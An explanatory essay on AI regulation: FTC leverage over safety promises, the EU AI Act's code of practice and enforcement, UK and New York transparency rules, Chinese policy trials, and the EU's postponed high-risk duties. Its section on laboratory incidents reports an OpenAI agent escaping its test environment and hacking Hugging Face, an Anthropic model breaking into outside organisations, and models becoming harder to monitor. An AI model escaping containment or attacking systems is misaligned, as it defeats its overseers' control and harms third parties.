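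This power is better suited to concrete promises to customers than to most safety frameworks. A company could argue that few people choose a chatbot because of its policy on biological weapons, or that a promise to assess risks "as appropriate" was too vague to mislead anyone. The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive statement under its general power, but it can obtain an order and seek penalties if the company violates that order. A company can also avoid liability by changing its promise before breaking it.

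Like SB 53, consumer law therefore gives companies a reason to promise less or use vaguer wording. The FTC already had this power when companies signed the White House commitments in 2023, so even those voluntary promises carried some legal risk, even if few people expected the FTC to act on them. An investigation doesn't establish that either company deceived anyone, and the FTC may focus on privacy or advertising claims instead of safety frameworks.

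### The EU code before enforcement

The EU gave developers of general-purpose models a detailed way to comply before it could punish them. Independent experts drafted a code of practice, published in July 2025, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter applies only to the most advanced models. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), companies that sign can follow the code to show that they comply with the AI Act, which gives them less paperwork and more legal certainty than other methods.

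Kroet (2025) reported that about 26 companies were among the first to sign the code, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Mistral. Meta refused, claiming that the code restricted innovation, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. An earlier copy of the European Commission's list of signatories has 28 companies besides xAI, and a later copy has 21, with eight names gone and one new. None of the eight, which included Lawise and Virtuo Turing, is a leading model developer, so the code's coverage of the most advanced models hardly changed. Some of them may have realised that the rules on general-purpose models didn't apply to them.

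The signatures are weak evidence that companies liked the code, because companies that refused to sign still had to comply with the AI Act. Developers were choosing between two ways of meeting the same duties, and Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. The US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. Meta's refusal shows that a large company could decline. It also gives researchers a comparison, but with only one such company they would struggle to separate the code's effect from Meta's other differences from the signatories.

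Signing the code doesn't guarantee that a company complies with the law. The European Parliament notes that only official harmonised standards create a legal presumption of compliance, and the Commission hadn't requested any for general-purpose models by October 2026. A signatory could therefore follow the code and still face a challenge from the Commission, although signing would probably help its defence.

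The code also handles revisions differently from SB 53. Zhu explains that signatories must maintain a safety framework and send each update to the AI Office. If the office keeps the files, it can compare versions even after a company has removed the old one from its website. The public can't make that comparison, so it depends on the office to notice when a company has weakened a commitment.

### What enforcement has changed since August 2026

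Before August 2026, the Commission could ask developers for information, but developers could decide how much to give. Pisonero Hernández reported that Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, had said answering would become mandatory that month. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* reproduces the procedures, which took effect on 10 August. They cover how companies give access to a model, how the Commission picks outside experts, and how a company can respond before the Commission imposes a fine.

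The possible penalties are far larger than California's. For a company with €20 billion in turnover, the maximum fine of 3% would be €600 million. Even if the company thought it had only a 1% chance of being fined the maximum, the expected penalty would be €6 million, several times California's maximum fine for one violation.

The chance of detection depends partly on staff, and the unit that evaluates models had 36 people when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The unit can require a company to answer questions, which saves some work, but someone still has to judge whether the answers are true. Civil society groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament complained in an open letter that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).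 They want the EU to be able to check claims about computing power and test results.

The first reported requests went out by early September and covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reports that Virkkunen didn't name the recipients, but said the Commission had left out some developers because it had already been in close dialogue with them. The informal year therefore influenced who received formal demands. This is sensible if those developers had already answered the questions, but it makes a count of requests a poor measure of which companies comply badly.

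### The first test over laboratory incidents

In the summer of 2026, an OpenAI agent escaped from its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. In separate tests, an Anthropic model reached the internet and broke into three outside organisations. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the European Commission was investigating both companies.

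Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily. The AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report recounted in *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026). This allows an unusually clean comparison of voluntary and compulsory disclosure, because the same office asked the same companies about the same events. According to Uuk, the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their security and risk assessments. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

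The Act lets the Commission fine a company for ignoring such a request or giving a misleading answer. Without the answers, outsiders can't tell how much more the companies disclosed once they could be fined. The Commission may also have been firm partly because of the incidents, which had become serious enough for it to convene a special meeting of its scientific panel on 9 October to discuss losses of control.

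The Act exempts research, and both incidents happened during testing, so some lawyers think they fall outside the Commission's authority. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites people familiar with the matter who think the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. If the exemption covers all testing before release, the Act's risk duties have a gap at the stage when developers know least about a new model.

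While the law was still a draft, someone could have looked for this gap cheaply by asking ten lawyers which duties apply when a model escapes during a test. A trial can reveal ambiguity only in the cases its organisers think to include, and the companies and researchers who tried out the AI Act mostly considered products such as hiring tools, where an escape makes little sense.

As of 6 December, the Commission was still assessing both companies' replies. Formal investigations could open that month or in January, according to a Bloomberg report that Stanciuc cites. The duty to assess and reduce severe risks had applied for almost a year when the incidents became public, so it didn't prevent them. It may have prevented others, but nobody knows how many incidents there would have been without it. The effect of a credible threat of fines is also unknown, since that threat began only in August.

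### Transparency rules in Britain and New York

Two older rules impose simpler duties, so it is easier to see whether organisations complied. Britain developed a standard form on which public bodies explain the algorithms they use, including what a tool does, why they use it and who checks it. Several bodies piloted the form, and the government then revised it. In February 2024, the government announced that central government departments would have to use it.

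The pilot had shown that an interested team could fill in the form, but it couldn't show that departments would find all their algorithms, get approval to describe them and publish the results. Departments published few records in the first months of the requirement, then larger batches from December 2024, after press criticism. That criticism may have had more effect than the requirement, but a backlog of forms awaiting approval would produce the same pattern.

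The British rule was compulsory but carried no legal penalty, because it rested on government policy instead of a statute. It is therefore a better guide to how organisations respond to instructions from their superiors than to how companies respond to a regulator that can punish them. Measuring compliance also requires a separate inventory of the algorithms in use, because a department with five published records might use five algorithms or fifty.

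New York City's law, enforceable since July 2023, carries fines. It requires employers using certain automated hiring tools to obtain an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify applicants. Some companies that sell hiring software had already commissioned audits voluntarily, so there was evidence that audits were possible. But the city had not run a pilot in which ordinary employers had to decide whether the law covered them.

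That decision turned out to be the main difficulty. For *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), student investigators looked for audits and notices on employers' websites and found that most employers had posted neither. Those employers didn't necessarily break the law, because the city's rules cover a tool only if it largely replaces human judgement, for example by outweighing every other factor in a decision. An employer that says its recruiters make the final choice can conclude it has nothing to publish, and an outsider can't tell that employer apart from one that uses no such tool or one that ignores the law.

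The exemption also rewards employers for adding a human reviewer on paper. If recruiters accept nearly every recommendation, applicants get neither real human judgement nor an audit of the machine. A trial limited to companies that had agreed to an audit would have missed this problem, because those companies would already have accepted that the rule applied to them.

The city's enforcement did little to resolve the uncertainty. In a December 2025 audit, the New York State Comptroller criticised it as ineffective, partly because the city relied on complaints. Rejected applicants seldom know which software an employer used, so they have little basis for a complaint. If every large employer had to file a short statement, even if only to explain why its tools fall outside the law, the city could choose some of the statements to check.

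### China's 633 policy experiments

The largest body of evidence on whether trial results carry over comes from China, where central ministries often try a policy in a few places before deciding whether to apply it nationally. *Policy Experimentation in China* (Wang and Yang, 2021) uses 19,812 government documents to trace 633 of these experiments between 1980 and 2020, on subjects including carbon trading and agricultural insurance. A later version appeared in the *Journal of Political Economy* in 2025.

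China's central government wanted representative trial sites, but more than 80% of the experiments took place in sites that were better off economically than the places left out. Random selection would have made that share about half. Wang and Yang attribute nearly half of the imbalance to conflicting incentives within the government. Local politicians with a good chance of promotion behaved differently from those close to retirement, and political patronage influenced which sites ministers chose.

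Local politicians also tried harder during a trial. Wang and Yang compared spending over time, between places and between policy areas, and found that local governments spent almost 5% more in areas relevant to the policy they were testing. The increase was greater where politicians had stronger hopes of promotion. The extra spending disappeared when the policy went national, presumably because politicians can't stand out by doing what everyone has to do.

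A made-up example shows how the two biases add up. Suppose a policy is worth 10 points in a well-off district and 4 in a poor one, and the country has equal numbers of each, so the policy's true average value is 7. If 80% of the trial districts are well off, the trial average rises to 8.8. If extra effort adds another 2 points, the measured average is 10.8, which is 54% too high. Researchers could correct for the mix of districts if they knew the policy's value in each type, but to correct for the extra effort, they would have to notice it and estimate how much it had helped.

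The central government didn't fully make these corrections. When local governments received unexpected income from land during an experiment, the policies they were testing were significantly more likely to become national, even though the income had nothing to do with the quality of the policies. Once a policy applied everywhere, places that resembled the trial sites benefited substantially more than the rest. This is strong evidence that the trial results failed to carry over, because it comes from tracking policies from trial to national rollout rather than from a prediction.

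The evidence applies only partly to AI rules. Local politicians wanted their experiments to succeed, and officials who run AI sandboxes may want the same, but firms that dislike a draft law have an incentive to make its trial fail. Wang and Yang also studied mainly economic and administrative policies, for which a district's wealth can be an advantage. A richer AI company might find a paperwork requirement easier to meet but have more to gain from evading a limit on its models.

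Trial sites can be chosen without favouring the policy. Wang and Yang cite research that found little such bias in experiments on cash transfers and small loans that two development research organisations initiated. Those organisations presumably had less to gain from choosing places where the policy would do well. An AI regulator could similarly let someone outside the agency choose the participants.

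China's record also obscures failed experiments, because officials rarely cancelled them openly and usually just stopped expanding them. A legislature that studied only the policies that reached national scale would conclude that trials nearly always succeed. The record of AI pilots may have the same gap, and publishing a list of every pilot at the start would make failures harder to overlook.

### Why the EU postponed its high-risk duties

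The AI Act's high-risk duties would have been the best test of whether trial results carry over to binding rules, because companies, researchers and regulators had tried out so many of them. The duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus postponed them. The Council adopted it on 29 June, according to Digital Policy Alert, and the postponement took effect six days before the deadline.

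The postponement was a response to delays, not to a failed trial. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives two main reasons: the technical standards that tell companies how to comply were late, and so were the national authorities and the arrangements for assessing products. It concludes that these delays had made compliance more burdensome than expected. The European Parliament's account supports the first reason. The Commission requested the standards in May 2023, and the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first standard appeared in October 2026, almost three and a half years after the request.

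According to Leaseurope, which represents the leasing industry, the Commission originally proposed to tie the start of the duties to the availability of standards and similar specifications, with a latest start date of December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act. The final law sets fixed dates instead. Companies can plan around a fixed date, but the same problem will return if the standards are still missing by then. The law firm Pinsent Masons describes the delay as extra time to produce standards, tools and guidelines, so its value depends on whether they are finished.

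Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the amendments were mostly cosmetic and only bought time, because the demands on high-risk systems were already excessive. That may be true, but the delay means that nobody has tested whether the demands are excessive. A company that struggled in 2026 might have done so because the requirement was unreasonable or because no standard explained how to meet it, and more time will help only with the second problem.

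The amendments changed the definition of "safety component" as well as the dates. The old definition had confused both appliedAI's assessors in 2023 and the employees who later tried to classify their own projects. The European Union conceded that it wasn't clear enough and could make too many systems high-risk. The difficulty people had in the paper exercises carried over into law, and legislators eventually acted on it. The trials may not have caused the change, because companies were also complaining directly.

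Under the new definition, a system performs a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to health or safety. A system meant solely to improve performance or convenience doesn't count. This should settle many doubts for providers acting in good faith, but others could exploit it to avoid the high-risk duties. The maker of an app that predicts lift breakdowns could describe it as a tool for efficient maintenance, even if building managers rely on it to keep people safe. A new paper exercise could test this by giving assessors two descriptions of the same app, one about safety and one about efficiency, and checking whether the second avoids those duties.

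The Omnibus also softened companies' duty, in force since February 2025, to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough. Companies now have to take measures to support their staff's understanding. The Commission had originally proposed ending companies' duty altogether. The European Union justified the change with stakeholders' experience and data on the burden for smaller companies. This evidence concerns the burden of the stricter duty and doesn't show whether it taught employees anything or reduced their mistakes.

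The extra time has made at least one more trial possible. From 2 December 2027, some organisations must assess a high-risk system's effects on people's fundamental rights before they start using it. Uuk reports that the Commission has drafted a template for this assessment, is taking comments until 15 January 2027, and invited organisations to volunteer by 4 December 2026 to test it. The final template will be compulsory, and organisations will have to notify the authorities of their results. If the Commission keeps the volunteers' assessments, it can later compare them with the compulsory ones to see whether organisations report as many risks when they have to send their results to a regulator.
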